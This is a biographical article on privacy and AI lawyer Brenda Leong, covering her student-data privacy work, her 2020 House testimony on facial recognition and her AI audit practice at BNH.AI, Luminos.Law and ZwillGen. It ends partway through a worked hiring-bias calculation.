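# Brenda Leong: From Air Force Service to AI Law

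## Who Brenda Leong is and how she came to AI law

Brenda Leong is an American lawyer who has directed the AI Division of ZwillGen since January 2025. ZwillGen is a Washington law firm that represents technology companies on privacy, cybersecurity and other internet matters. According to the firm's profile, *Brenda Leong*, lawyers and data scientists in the division work together to write companies' AI policies, test AI systems for weaknesses and audit the models that companies use. Leong came to AI law from a privacy nonprofit, where she first worked on the records that schools keep on children.

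Her career in outline:

- Before law school: US Air Force, including policy and legislative affairs work (no published dates).
- 2014: law degree, then legal and policy fellow at the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington nonprofit on data privacy.
- By May 2015: senior counsel and director of operations, FPF.
- By 2019: senior counsel and director of strategy, FPF.
- By January 2020: senior counsel and director of AI and ethics, FPF.
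- After FPF: partner, later managing partner, at BNH.AI, a law firm devoted to AI that changed its name to Luminos.Law.
- Since January 2025: director of the AI Division, ZwillGen.

Most of this comes from profiles that employers and event hosts have published, and the subjects of such profiles often write them. The Federalist Society, a lawyers' association that lists Leong as an event participant, warns readers that the person usually supplies the biography and that the society does not edit it. D.C. Bar's speaker page, *Brenda Leong*, matches ZwillGen's profile almost word for word, so several profiles that agree may all come from a single source.

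Leong's jobs are better documented than her military service and degrees, for which the only sources are the profiles. A reporter for Education Week gave her FPF title in May 2015. Her *Written Statement of Brenda Leong* (2020), submitted to a House committee hearing on facial recognition, gives her title as of 15 January that year, though in her own words. Cybersecurity Law Report's *ZwillGen Launches AI Division in Washington, D.C*, a trade press article on her latest move, reports that she and a colleague, Jey Kumarasamy, came from Luminos.Law as part of a group acquisition.

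### Air Force and law school

Leong's Air Force service is the least documented part of her record. It included policy and legislative affairs work from the Pentagon and the State Department, according to *Brenda Leong*, a Future of Privacy Forum staff page. *Brenda Leong, AIGP, CIPP/US*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), the professional association for privacy and AI governance, states that she "served a career in the US Air Force" before law school. Legislative affairs is the military's term for its dealings with Congress, such as answering members' questions and preparing officials for hearings. Her profiles don't specify which of these tasks she did, her rank, her specialty or the years she served, and none uses the word "officer".

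Leong graduated magna cum laude from George Mason University School of Law in 2014. ZwillGen lists her field there as telecommunication law, along with an undated business degree in computer information systems and management from Baylor University. It is unclear how much of this training she used in the Air Force. She is licensed to practise law in the District of Columbia and Virginia.

### The argument over school data

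Much of a privacy lawyer's work takes place outside court. When a company plans to collect personal data, the lawyer works out which laws apply and checks the plan against them, writes the contract terms that bind the company's suppliers, and drafts the notice that customers will see. At a policy organisation such as FPF, lawyers use the same knowledge to write comments on bills, industry codes of conduct and guides for the public.

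That was Leong's first legal job. EdSurge's *Brenda Leong*, an author note on an education-technology news site, describes her as a legal and policy fellow who mainly supported FPF's work on education privacy. She worked on standards for companies that sell software to schools, and worked with advocates for parents and teachers on what to do about the growing amount of student data.

She arrived during a dispute over student data. Schools were moving homework, tests and records onto systems run by outside companies. Supporters expected the data to improve teaching, while many parents wanted to know who could see it and whether anyone could sell it. The usual example was inBloom, a data platform that had recently collapsed. In *FERPA* (2014), its announcement of a website on student privacy law, the Future of Privacy Forum blamed poor communication and privacy fears. It treated the collapse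 as a warning that legitimate worries could stop useful technology. Parents who had opposed inBloom could just as well see the collapse as a success.

Herold (2014) reported in Education Week that October that 21 states already had new student-privacy measures. California had just enacted one of the most aggressive, a law to restrict what outside vendors could do with students' data.

The companies responded with the Student Privacy Pledge, which FPF and the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, published on 7 October 2014. Future of Privacy Forum's *K-12 Student Privacy Pledge Announced* (2014) lists a dozen commitments on how school vendors collect, keep and use personal information, including limits on data sales, retention, profiling and advertising. Microsoft, Edmodo and Houghton Mifflin Harcourt were among the first to sign. Three days later, Leong welcomed the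 White House's notice of the Pledge in a two-sentence post, filed under *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy blog* (2014), which is her earliest dated publication at FPF. There is no record of whether she helped draft the commitments, but she recommended them to schools the following year.

Signing was voluntary, but the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that deceive the public, and breaking a published promise can count as deception. FPF therefore called the Pledge "legally enforceable". Critics doubted that the promise was worth much. When the Pledge launched, EdWeek Market Brief's *Student-Privacy Pledge for Ed-Tech Providers Draws Praise, Criticism* quoted the remark that countless others had not signed. Two years later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, praised the attempt to set industry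 norms but argued that loopholes in the fine print kept the Pledge from protecting students' data.

This second objection is more serious. More companies could sign, and they did. EdSurge's *Edtech's Privacy Pledge Is Going Away* (2025) put the final number above 400. But the number of signatures shows only that companies found the terms acceptable, not that the terms were strict or that anyone kept them. FPF retired the Pledge on 25 April 2025, and its *Student Privacy Pledge* (2025) attributes this to changes in technology and policy.

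### What Leong argued

Leong spent much of this period explaining the law to the people it affected. In April 2015, the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), the National PTA and the online-safety group ConnectSafely published a guide for parents. FPF's *Parents Rights To Student Data Privacy* (2015) lists the questions the guide answered, including who has access to a child's information, when a parent can opt out of sharing, and how to have a record corrected or deleted. Leong, by then senior counsel and director of operations, presented the guide to the press.

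Most of the guide covered two federal laws. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) limits what online services may collect from children under 13 and requires a parent's consent for some sharing. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), from 1974, gives parents access to their children's school records and restricts whom schools may show them to. Leong told Armitage (2015), in *Parents’ Guide to Student Data-Privacy Policy Released by Advocacy Group*, that such laws "do a good job at what they were designed to do", but some predated electronic records and needed updating. Representatives Luke Messer and Jared Polis had introduced a federal student-privacy bill the same week. Leong called the bill a useful step in the debate and said FPF wanted it to give parents more say, through consent, over how companies shared and used the data.

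She also wrote for the education press, often with Jules Polonetsky, FPF's executive director. In October 2015, *Getting Student Data Security Right* (Leong and Polonetsky, 2015) drew on an FPF survey of public school parents. More than seven in ten were comfortable with an electronic record of their child's education if the school protected it properly, and almost all were more likely to support such records if the law or the school required proper security. The finding is useful but easy to overstate, because parents were asked about records that would be properly protected, and many of them worried that the records would not be safe.

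According to the Future of Privacy Forum's list of press coverage, *FPF Media Hits* (2016), Leong wrote with the philosopher Evan Selinger that year about schools' careless use of social media, and reporters quoted her on a Pennsylvania privacy bill, the security of online testing and Google's handling of student data.

Her fullest argument from these years concerns a narrow legal question with large practical effects. FERPA lets a school share records with "school officials" who need them for educational purposes. Does a software company count as one? Leong (2016), in *When Are Edtech Companies ‘School Officials’?*, answered that it can, and began from history. Schools had long relied on bus companies, photographers and parent volunteers, and the law's sponsors had spoken in 1974 of "schools and their agents", but the text of the law did not deal with vendors. In 2008 the Department of Education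 wrote the existing practice into its rules, on three conditions:

- the vendor does a job for which the school would otherwise use its own employees;
- the school directly controls how the vendor uses and maintains the records;
- the vendor accepts limits on using the information and passing it on.

"Direct control" is the difficult part, since no school can supervise a cloud provider's data centre. Leong argued that a contract can provide this control if it gives the school legal control over what happens to the data, including when the vendor deletes it. Some privacy advocates called the rule a loophole because it gives companies access to children's records. She replied that it treats the vendor as the school's agent, much as a bank's website provider acts as the customer's "banker" when the customer checks a balance.

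The reply is sound as an account of the legal concept, but it does less to address the advocates' practical worry that a busy school district will sign whatever contract the vendor offers. Leong conceded that it was fair to ask whether schools were writing proper contracts, but she offered no figures on how many were. Her comparison with hospitals also has a weakness. She noted that patients can bring a claim against a hospital if hackers steal records from its contractor. Parents have less legal recourse under FERPA, because the US Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that a student could not use federal civil rights law to enforce FERPA's limits on disclosure. That leaves most of the enforcement to the Department of Education and the schools themselves.

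Her position was also in some tension with what she had told Education Week a year earlier. She had wanted the federal bill to require more parental consent, and now she was defending an exception meant to let schools proceed without it. The two positions are consistent if consent governs extra uses of the data and contracts govern the ordinary running of a school, but then much depends on who decides which uses are ordinary.

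### From student data to AI

Leong moved into AI without changing employer. Brookings' *Brenda Leong*, an undated author note from her time as director of operations, already lists biometrics (the measurement of faces, voices and other bodily features) and artificial intelligence alongside student data. As director of strategy, she managed FPF's work on biometrics, especially facial recognition, and on the ethics and privacy of AI. O'Reilly's *Brenda Leong*, a 2019 conference profile, describes the same duties. By the time she testified to Congress in January 2020, AI was in her title. None of these profiles explains why she made the change. The school work had given her practice with a problem that recurs in AI, which is how an organisation stays responsible for a system that someone else built and runs.

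Lawyers call the general answer AI governance, meaning the policies, roles and checks an organisation uses to decide which AI it uses and how to limit the risks. If a company wants software to rank job applicants, for example, governance settles in advance who must approve the purchase, who must find out what data the software relies on, and who has the authority to switch it off if it starts rejecting good candidates. In ZwillGen's *Building AI Law Amid Legal Uncertainty* (2025), a summary of a podcast interview, Leong observes that many organisations now treat this oversight as a critical business function as well as a matter of legal compliance.

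An AI audit is a structured examination of one system against legal and technical standards, with documented results. For the hiring software, an auditor might compare how often it recommends men and women. Leong argues in the same interview that a meaningful audit needs lawyers and data scientists working closely together. A statistician can measure the gap between the two groups, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether a gap of that size creates legal liability. AI auditing was not as settled as accounting when Leong was building her practice. In BC Law Magazine's *A Meeting of the Minds* (2024), a specialist in applied algorithmic ethics said that the field had no standardised way of testing or auditing, even as lawmakers in the European Union, New York City and Colorado were making audits compulsory.

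Red teaming is more adversarial. Testers try to make an AI system produce harmful or unlawful output to find its weaknesses before a customer or an attacker does. With a chatbot, they might rephrase a forbidden request many times or present it as part of a fictional story, and record which attempts succeed.

Professional listings show two IAPP certifications after Leong's name, CIPP/US and AIGP. CIPP/US stands for Certified Information Privacy Professional for the United States, and Leong held it by 2019. In *Strauss Cyber Fellow Check In* (2021), a note about another graduate, the Strauss Center at the University of Texas says the CIPP programme covers privacy laws, how regulators enforce them, and the legal requirements for handling and transferring data. AIGP, the newer certification, stands for AI Governance Professional. Its exam covers how AI systems work, which laws and standards apply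 to them, and how organisations should manage their development and use. Both certifications show that the holder has learned a body of knowledge, but neither is a licence to practise law or requires the holder to have audited a system.

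## Advising Congress on facial recognition

Leong probably became FPF's director of AI and ethics in late 2019, since the programme for an O'Reilly conference that September still gave her previous title. According to her FPF staff page, she continued her work on biometrics, oversaw privacy analysis of AI and machine learning, and wrote educational material for privacy professionals. Her posts for FPF include *The Spectrum of AI*, a companion to an FPF infographic.

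She had already written about machine learning with Immuta, a data-software company. *Beyond Explainability*, a 2018 guide to managing the risks of machine-learning models, lists her as an author alongside Immuta's Andrew Burt, who later became her law partner. *Warning Signs*, which Immuta co-published in 2019, covered models that leak private data and attackers who manipulate models. The fullest record of her advice to legislators is her testimony at the House hearing on facial recognition on 15 January 2020.

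### The principles behind the testimony

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) had set out its position sixteen months before the hearing in *Privacy Principles for Facial Recognition Technology in Commercial Applications* (2018). The principles cover consent, use in context, transparency, security, privacy by design, accuracy and access, and accountability. Leong wrote the announcement, according to a repost on a privacy blog, *Understanding Facial Detection, Characterization, and Recognition Technologies and Privacy Principles* (Dissent, 2018). She later told Congress that FPF had developed the principles with the technology's makers and its current and prospective business users, but she did not mention consumer groups.

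Companies already had some federal guidance from the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency that had opened talks between industry and consumer advocates in 2014. The resulting guidelines, NTIA's *Privacy Best Practice Recommendations For Commercial Facial Recognition Use*, left companies to decide how to apply each one. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) was more definite about consent. When Microsoft and the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University, pressed for new rules, FPF repeated its call for express consent in *Calls for Regulation on Facial Recognition Technology*.

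The principles did not cover police, border control or other government uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Releases Understanding Facial Detection, Characterization, and Recognition Technologies and Privacy Principles* said those uses needed public debate and regulation but made no recommendations about them. This became awkward at the hearing, where many members cared more about government surveillance than about facial recognition in shops.

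### Four technologies under one name

The House Committee on Oversight and Reform was holding its third hearing on the subject in that Congress. Some members had a personal interest in it. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had run Amazon's software on photographs of members of Congress, and it had wrongly matched 28 of them, three from this committee, to people arrested for crimes. Leong spoke first of five witnesses. Her opening argument was that not every camera that looks at faces is performing facial recognition, and her written statement separates four technologies:

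- Detection finds a face in an image. A camera does this when it draws a square round someone's head in order to focus.
- Characterisation estimates traits such as age, sex or mood from a single image. A display in a shop might record that young women smiled at a product while older men walked past.
- Verification, or one-to-one matching, checks a claimed identity. An employee presents an ID card at an office door, and the system compares her face with the record for that card and no other.
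- Identification, or one-to-many matching, looks for an unknown person in a database, as police do when they search driving-licence photographs for a suspect. It may return several candidates.

Leong reserved the term "facial recognition" for verification and identification, because only these compare a face with a stored record of a particular person. Meredith Whittaker, AI Now's co-founder and a former Google employee, deliberately used it for all four in *Written Testimony of Meredith Whittaker* (2020). She argued that vendors often sell facial analysis as an add-on to recognition and train both on the same data, so flaws in the data can affect every product. Leong's definitions are more useful for drafting a law, which has to specify what it regulates, but they are less help to a shopper, who can't tell from looking at a camera which software it uses. Leong acknowledged this problem in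 her statement.

The distinction also matters for reading the evidence on bias. In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained that critics of facial recognition kept citing two studies that had instead tested software that guesses a person's sex. Leong made the same mistake in her statement when she cited a news article about one of those studies to support her remark that recognition systems had well-documented accuracy problems across race and gender.

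### Templates and thresholds

Facial recognition software finds the face in a photograph and converts it into a biometric template, a string of numbers that represents its features. In current systems, a neural network trained on many labelled photographs of other people usually does this. To enrol someone, the operator stores the template with a code that links it to the person's other records. When the person returns, the system makes a new template and compares it with the stored one. Each company computes templates in its own way, so one company's system typically cannot read another's templates.

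Leong told the committee that no reputable system stores the photograph with the template and that nobody can recreate the biometric from the template. The second claim was too strong, because Guangcan Mai and colleagues had published a method in 2018 for reconstructing face images from the templates of neural-network systems. A stolen template may still be harder to exploit than a stolen password, but the victim cannot change her face as she could a password.

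Two photographs of the same person never produce identical templates, so the software gives each comparison a similarity score and the operator chooses a threshold, *T*. A score at or above *T* counts as a match. This creates two kinds of error:

- false positive rate = the share of comparisons between different people that score *T* or more;
- false negative rate = the share of comparisons of a person with herself that score below *T*.

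Raising the threshold *T* reduces false positives and increases false negatives, while lowering it does the reverse. A bank worried about impostors might set a high threshold and accept that some genuine customers will have to try twice. Representative Mark Meadows said that the test that misidentified his colleagues used an 80 per cent threshold, and that one so low would produce many false positives.

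Most operators apply one threshold to everybody, which turns differences in scores between groups into unequal treatment. If the software tends to give higher scores to images of two different elderly women than to images of two different young men, the same threshold will produce more false matches among the women.

A larger database also makes a false match more likely. If each comparison independently has a probability *p* of a false match, a search of *N* templates will produce at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at one in a million and *N* at 1.6 million, that is about 80 per cent. Real comparisons are not fully independent, and search software can compensate to some extent, but the calculation shows why an error rate that is excellent for unlocking a phone can be poor for a police search.

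Leong made the same point with Apple's Face ID, which unlocks an iPhone by verifying its owner's face. In writing and in answer to a question, she put its false positive rate at roughly 1 in 10 million, which she said was acceptable for a phone but fell far short of what a terrorist watch list would need. Her figure was too low by a factor of ten. Apple's *FaceID Security Guide*, written for the iPhone X, puts the chance that a random person could unlock the phone at approximately 1 in 1,000,000. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* now says less than 1 in 1,000,000, with a higher risk for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. The correction helps her argument, since the phone standard is even further from what a watch list requires.

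Some police searches work without a threshold. The software returns a fixed number of the closest faces, perhaps 50, and an officer decides whether any of them is the suspect. Jake Parker of the Security Industry Association, a trade body, correctly told the committee that NIST considered differences in the algorithm's false positives "immaterial" in such searches. NIST's reason was that the software returns the same number of candidates whoever the suspect is. But Grother and colleagues added that the outcome then depends on the human reviewer, citing evidence that people are often poor at matching faces and that their performance varies with race and sex. Leong also wanted a human to make the final decision on any suggested match. Elsewhere in her statement, she wrote that keeping "humans in the loop" would not cure biased software, which needed trained people to test and correct it.

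### What the NIST study found

NIST had published its study less than a month before the hearing, and almost every witness cited it. The researchers ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people. The images came from US mugshots, immigration and visa applications, and border crossings.

They found false positive rates differed far more between groups than false negative rates did. False positive rates often varied by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor of less than 3. On the immigration photographs, false positive rates were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans, although several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces. On the mugshots, American Indians had the highest false positive rates. Women had more false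 positives than men, and children and the elderly had more than middle-aged adults.

Leong summarised NIST's findings by saying that accuracy was 100 times worse for certain groups, but that the best systems showed differences NIST called "undetectable". The factor of 100 applied to false positives, not to accuracy as a whole. Whittaker made the same mistake when she said that some systems were "100 times less accurate" for Black and Asian people. NIST used "undetectable" only about false positives, and only for some highly accurate one-to-many algorithms. Price (2019) notes in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* that the one-to-many test used a single FBI database of 1.6 million mugshots, not the full set of images. Leong's written version, that the best systems on the market had no detectable difference in accuracy, claimed more than the study had found.

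A large ratio can also describe a small risk. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favours wider use of technology, pointed out that ten times an error rate of 0.01 per cent is still 0.1 per cent. His arithmetic was right, but the number of people affected also depends on how many checks the system runs. At 0.01 per cent, 50,000 checks produce about five false matches. At a hundred times that rate, they produce about 500, and each could lead to an argument with a security guard or something worse.

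Leong told Representative Jimmy Gomez, one of the members Amazon's software had misidentified, that the largest government and commercial buyers overwhelmingly used algorithms that were among the best in NIST's tests, so the worst performers had a disproportionately small share of the market. This would be important if true, but she gave no figures. Whittaker replied that no public record showed which algorithms organisations were using or where, and that nobody could check whether laboratory results held up in a stadium or an amusement park. Charles Romine, NIST's witness, confirmed that the institute tests algorithms, not the systems that customers install. Amazon had not submitted its algorithm to NIST for testing.

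### Consent in proportion to identification

Leong's main recommendation was that Congress tie consent requirements to how closely a system identifies a person. Opt-in consent requires a company to get a person's clear agreement before it begins, while an opt-out rule lets it go ahead until the person objects.

| Use | Consent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | None | A counter at a shop entrance |
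| Characterisation without identifying data | None | A display that estimates viewers' ages |
| Persistent identifier with no link to other personal data | Opt-out | A shop that recognises a returning visitor but does not know who she is |
| Verification | Opt-in, at enrolment | Entry to an office |
| Identification | Opt-in, before matching begins | A hotel that greets enrolled guests by name |

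FPF set a fairly high standard for the opt-in. A customer must understand that the company will use facial recognition. She does not necessarily consent by accepting a privacy policy or letting someone take her picture.

Castro objected to requiring opt-in for everything. He observed that a business that wants to keep sex offenders out is unlikely to persuade them to enrol. FPF's principles already exempted security, fraud prevention and the protection of property from the consent rule, provided that the company gave notice and never used the data for anything else. Leong told the committee that exceptions should be "few, narrow, and clearly defined", but she did not mention this one in her written statement or spoken testimony.

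The omission matters because security is among the most common reasons businesses identify strangers. In her statement, Leong described a retail chain that compiles its own list of "known" offenders, has no clear standard for adding people, tells none of them, and shares the list with other companies. She called this a potential harm. Yet FPF's principles would let the chain scan customers' faces for security without their consent, as long as it gave notice and met the other requirements, such as letting people correct mistakes. Late in the hearing, Leong described a much stricter rule than the one FPF had published, telling Representative Mark DeSaulnier that companies should not use facial recognition in a commercial setting unless a person had said they wanted it.

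A one-to-many system also processes bystanders' faces before they can consent, because it has to scan them to find that they are not in the database. Representative Jody Hice raised this problem about Atlanta's airport, where thousands of people walk past the cameras. Castro answered that international passengers could decline the facial scan and show an agent their passports. That works for someone at a kiosk but does not protect people whom a camera scans from across a hall.

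### Whittaker's case for a halt

Whittaker's objection went beyond consent. She wanted lawmakers to halt government and commercial use in sensitive areas until the communities most affected had shaped the rules and researchers had studied the risks. She argued that even a perfectly accurate system would let employers, landlords and police watch people who have less power than they do. Her example was a Brooklyn apartment complex whose landlord planned to replace key entry with facial recognition. The tenants feared that he would use the records to harass and evict them, and more accurate software would have made that easier.

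She also thought that technical standards could do harm if they became the only safeguard, because a company could point to a passing score and ignore how its customers used the product. She doubted that consent would work in practice, since people have spent twenty years clicking through notices without reading them. Several members from both parties shared her view of accuracy. Meadows said he was less worried about a system misidentifying Gomez than about someone misusing a correct identification.

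Castro saw more danger in bans on facial recognition. He cited airlines that use it to board passengers faster, hospitals that use it to confirm they are treating the right patient, and tools that help blind people recognise others. He wanted broader NIST testing, performance standards for government purchases, and a warrant requirement when authorities track people's movements.

Leong's position was between theirs, though her answers about particular places were closer to Whittaker's than her prepared testimony was. In the hearing transcript, the House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Facial Recognition Technology (Part III)* (2020), she told Representative Ayanna Pressley that there was "no good justification" for facial recognition in a K–12 school. She said schools were buying it out of fear of shootings, which it did little to prevent. Her employer, the Future of Privacy Forum, had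 already supported a moratorium on such security systems in New York's public schools in 2019, while warning against a ban so broad that it covered other security programmes, according to its *FPF Director of AI & Ethics Testifies Before Congress on Facial Recognition*.

Leong told Representative Rashida Tlaib that a landlord should first say what problem he was trying to solve with facial recognition. She said the database should include only residents who opted in, and that existing discrimination law would still apply. An opt-in rule protects tenants who can refuse without consequences, but it is weaker where the landlord controls the lease and the front door, which was Whittaker's point about power. Tlaib favoured a complete ban on facial recognition in federally funded housing.

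Leong also agreed with Whittaker that audits were essential and that their value depended on the standards behind them. She suggested that government agencies could limit their purchases to systems that NIST or another independent tester had evaluated by a method open to inspection. She told DeSaulnier that guards at the entrance to the House building had screened her for weapons that morning without asking her name. She did not want to lose that anonymity just because cameras could identify her.

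### Emotion detection and liability

Leong was most sceptical about software that is supposed to read emotions. In her written statement, she called the science behind it "bad or incomplete and unproven". She argued that observers disagree about whether a person is smiling, and that their judgements vary with race, gender and culture. Even when they agree, a smile does not establish that the person is happy, and being happy at that moment is weak evidence of her character or what she will do next.

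She warned the committee about schools that use such software to judge whether pupils are paying attention. Children in a classroom cannot leave, and a label the software attaches to a child may be very hard to challenge later. When Representative Deb Haaland asked about employers who score video interviews, Leong worried that applicants might not know what data the employer was collecting or whether it affected the decision. Whittaker added that software trained on a firm's current high performers would favour people who resembled them.

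This exposes a weakness in the consent tiers. Leong ranked systems by how closely they identify someone, so the lightest rule applied to the technology whose science she trusted least. An emotion detector that stores no template needs no consent, even though an employer could reject an applicant because of its result. FPF recommended notice for characterisation and attention to discrimination, and Leong said these systems carried significant risks of their own. But a rule based on identification doesn't address whether an employer should act on a guess about someone's mood.

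She also warned that even deciding who is liable for a mistake "immediately" becomes complex. If a store detains an innocent customer after a false match, the developer may have trained the algorithm on too few faces like hers, the installer may have placed the camera badly, the store may have set the match threshold too low, and the guard may have ignored an obvious difference. Leong listed manufacturers, programmers, business users and individual consumers among those who might share responsibility, but she did not propose a way to divide it.

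### The law after the hearing

In January 2020, no federal statute dealt specifically with commercial facial recognition. Illinois, Texas and Washington had biometric privacy laws, and general consumer-protection law applied everywhere. Leong preferred a comprehensive federal privacy law with stronger protection for biometric data, partly because separate laws already defined biometrics differently. Castro also wanted a federal law, but one that would override state laws and not let individuals sue. Whittaker pointed to Illinois, where individuals can sue, and noted that victims must first discover the misuse and then be able to afford a lawsuit.

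The committee's chair, Carolyn Maloney, promised a facial recognition bill "in the very near future". That Congress ended without passing one, and by the end of 2025 later Congresses had not passed a comprehensive privacy law either. States and regulators did more than Congress. New York put a moratorium on facial recognition in schools in 2020 and banned it there in 2023. Colorado began requiring consent for the collection of biometric identifiers in July 2025. But Illinois limited damages in 2024, so that a person whose biometrics a company collects repeatedly in the same way can recover only once.

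The federal case closest to Leong's testimony involved the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission barred the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The agency alleged that Rite Aid's stores had used a watch list of suspected shoplifters and had wrongly accused customers, and that false matches were more likely in Black and Asian communities. Leong had described much the same kind of list to Congress, and FPF's principles exempted this security use from consent. The agency based its case on the company's failure to take reasonable precautions, such as testing the system's accuracy and training its staff.

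## Testing companies' AI systems for legal risk

By December 2022, Leong was a partner at BNH.AI, a small Washington law firm whose business was the kind of testing that Rite Aid allegedly skipped. The firm tested companies' AI systems before a regulator or plaintiff asked about them.

### A law firm that a data scientist could co-own

Andrew Burt, the Immuta lawyer who had worked with Leong on the 2018 guide to machine-learning risk, founded BNH.AI with the data scientist Patrick Hall. According to The Global Legal Post's *Immuta chief legal officer co-launches Washington DC-based AI legal boutique*, Immuta incubated the firm. Both founders kept their other jobs, Burt as Immuta's chief legal officer and Hall at H2O.ai, an open-source AI software company. Burt (2026) dates the founding to 2019 in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package*, though the trade press did not report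 the launch until about March 2020.

They needed Washington's rules on who may own a law firm. US jurisdictions have traditionally forbidden lawyers to share fees with nonlawyers, for fear that an outside owner would push lawyers to put profit before clients. The District of Columbia has allowed a narrow exception since 1991. *What You Need to Know About Proposed Changes to Rules* (Soysal, Mason and Carroll, 2026) lists the conditions. The firm may only provide legal services. The nonlawyer must do professional work that helps the firm provide them, follow the lawyers' code of conduct and not interfere with the lawyers' judgement. The lawyer partners are responsible for any breach.

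Hall could therefore be a partner in the firm and share its profits, rather than an employee or a consultant as he would have been elsewhere. Leong told Murph (2022), in *BNH.AI Experts Seek to Demystify AI Vulnerabilities & Risks in Upcoming CLE*, that the District was the only US jurisdiction to allow this. That was true when the firm launched (Washington Lawyer, 2020) but no longer true when she spoke, because Arizona had dropped its ban in 2020.

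The D.C. Bar has since proposed loosening the exception. Legal services would have to be a firm's "principal" purpose instead of its only one, its other services would have to be related to law, and clients would have to be told about any nonlawyer owners. The D.C. Court of Appeals took comments until 12 August 2026. The change would give a firm of lawyers and data scientists more room to sell testing alongside legal advice.

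### When Leong joined, and whether she was a founder

Leong joined BNH.AI between her testimony in January 2020 and the D.C. Bar interview of December 2022, which calls her a partner. The firm was renamed Luminos.Law between that interview and April 2024. Burt was still managing partner that month, so Leong took over the post later in 2024, before the firm was sold at the end of the year.

Sources conflict on whether she also founded the firm. Andrews's IAPP news report, *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*, calls her a co-founder, but Burt names only himself and Hall. The evidence favours Burt's version, because the launch report mentions the same two people and Leong was working at FPF in the year he gives for the founding. In the 2022 interview, she credited "the firm's co-founders" with taking the opportunity the D.C. rule offered, though she then said "we". ZwillGen's profile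 of her says only that she was managing partner and that she and her team pioneered many of the audit and testing processes the firm now uses.

### From law firm to software, and the sale

Burt writes that the firm soon reached the limits of what its people could do by hand. They had built software for their own use, but selling it widely required a development team and outside investors. Law firms could not take outside investment, and the D.C. exception did not apply because it covers only owners who work in the firm.

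So they put the software into a separate company, Luminos.AI. Burt founded it in 2023 with Mike Schiller, formerly of Immuta, and it launched publicly in April 2024. It had raised $1.7 million in a round led by the venture fund Bloomberg Beta, according to *AI legal risk company spins off from DC law firm* (Dino, 2024). Its products included a "bias calculator" and a tool that writes compliance documents. IAPP coverage describes a prototype called Judicial AI, which turned legal standards into a written "constitution" and used it to train an AI "judge" to evaluate other systems' output.

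ZwillGen bought the law firm but not the software company. Talks began in autumn 2024, the sale closed on 31 December, and ZwillGen announced it on 8 January 2025. Bloomberg Law's *ZwillGen Adds Artificial Intelligence Expertise From Luminos.Law* (2025) reports that ZwillGen acquired the lawyers, data scientists, technology and "proprietary processes", but gives no price. JDJournal's *ZwillGen Expands into AI and Privacy Law with Strategic Acquisition* (2025) puts the team at six people. Marc Zwillinger, ZwillGen's founder, told Andrews that his firm had not been able to offer this kind of testing before. Leong wanted more resources and a broader range of AI work.

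The two businesses have since launched two products together. The first, announced in July 2025, is a "Law Library" inside the Luminos.AI platform that automates risk assessments, bias tests and certificates that a data set no longer identifies people (ZwillGen, 2025). The second, announced in March 2026, supplies AI policies, vendor checks and incident response plans (ZwillGen, 2026). ZwillGen's lawyers write these for each client, and the software then implements them.

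### How the work proceeds

ZwillGen keeps its own procedures private. The table gives the usual order of such work, with hiring software as the example.

| Step | The lawyer | The data scientist |
|---|---|---|
| List the AI in use | Asks who bought each system and which decisions it affects | Finds out what data trained it and whether it changes over time |
| Find the laws that apply | Matches each use to statutes, regulators and contracts | Explains what the system actually does with applicants' data |
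| Choose the tests | Identifies the groups the law protects and the comparison a court would expect | Picks the measure and works out how much data it needs |
| Run the tests | Directs the work and controls who sees the results | Runs the software and checks whether chance could explain the results |
| Fix the faults | Checks that the remedy is itself lawful | Changes the inputs, the training data or the cut-off score, then tests again |
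| Document the result | Records the legal reasoning and the decision | Records the data and method so that someone else can repeat the test |

Leong told Andrews that governance depends on a company first knowing what AI it is using, how it works and what protections it needs. Not every system needs a full audit. LuminosAI's *Announcing the ZwillGen Law Library* describes separating systems that pose concrete risks, and so need legal analysis, from lower-risk ones that don't. Software that ranks job applicants would need that analysis, while a spam filter at most companies would not.

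The relevant law often doesn't mention AI. Hiring software falls under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. If the software analyses faces in video interviews, a state biometrics law may also apply.

The choice of tests depends on what could go wrong, such as bias or sabotage. Leong explained to Murph that an attacker can damage a machine-learning system without hacking into it, by "poisoning" it with false input data. Attackers can also work out how a model behaves and find ways around it, or discover whose records are in its data. The testers would add red teaming for a chatbot.

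Burt admitted to Vanian (2021), in *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*, that lawyers and data scientists find this collaboration awkward. Hall had told him that lawyers feel they have accomplished something when they sit in a room and talk, while data scientists feel they have wasted their time if nobody writes code. But some decisions require both professions, such as how to divide the people in a data set into groups for a fairness test. A data scientist could divide applicants in hundreds of ways, and only some of them matter legally.

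Repairs also need both professions. If the software recommends too few women, the quickest remedy is to add points to every woman's score, but the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids this. Even throwing out the results can be unlawful. New Haven discarded the results of a fire department promotion exam because white candidates had done better on it. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a lawsuit over the exam. A safer repair is to find an input that lowers women's scores but predicts little about job performance, remove it and test the software again. Because some models change as they take in new data, software that passes once may fail a later test.

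### A worked bias test

In a hypothetical example, an employer's software screens 100 men and 100 women and recommends 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interviews.

- selection rate for men = 60 ÷ 100 = 60%
- selection rate for women = 40 ÷ 100 = 40%
- impact ratio = 40% ÷ 60% = 0.67

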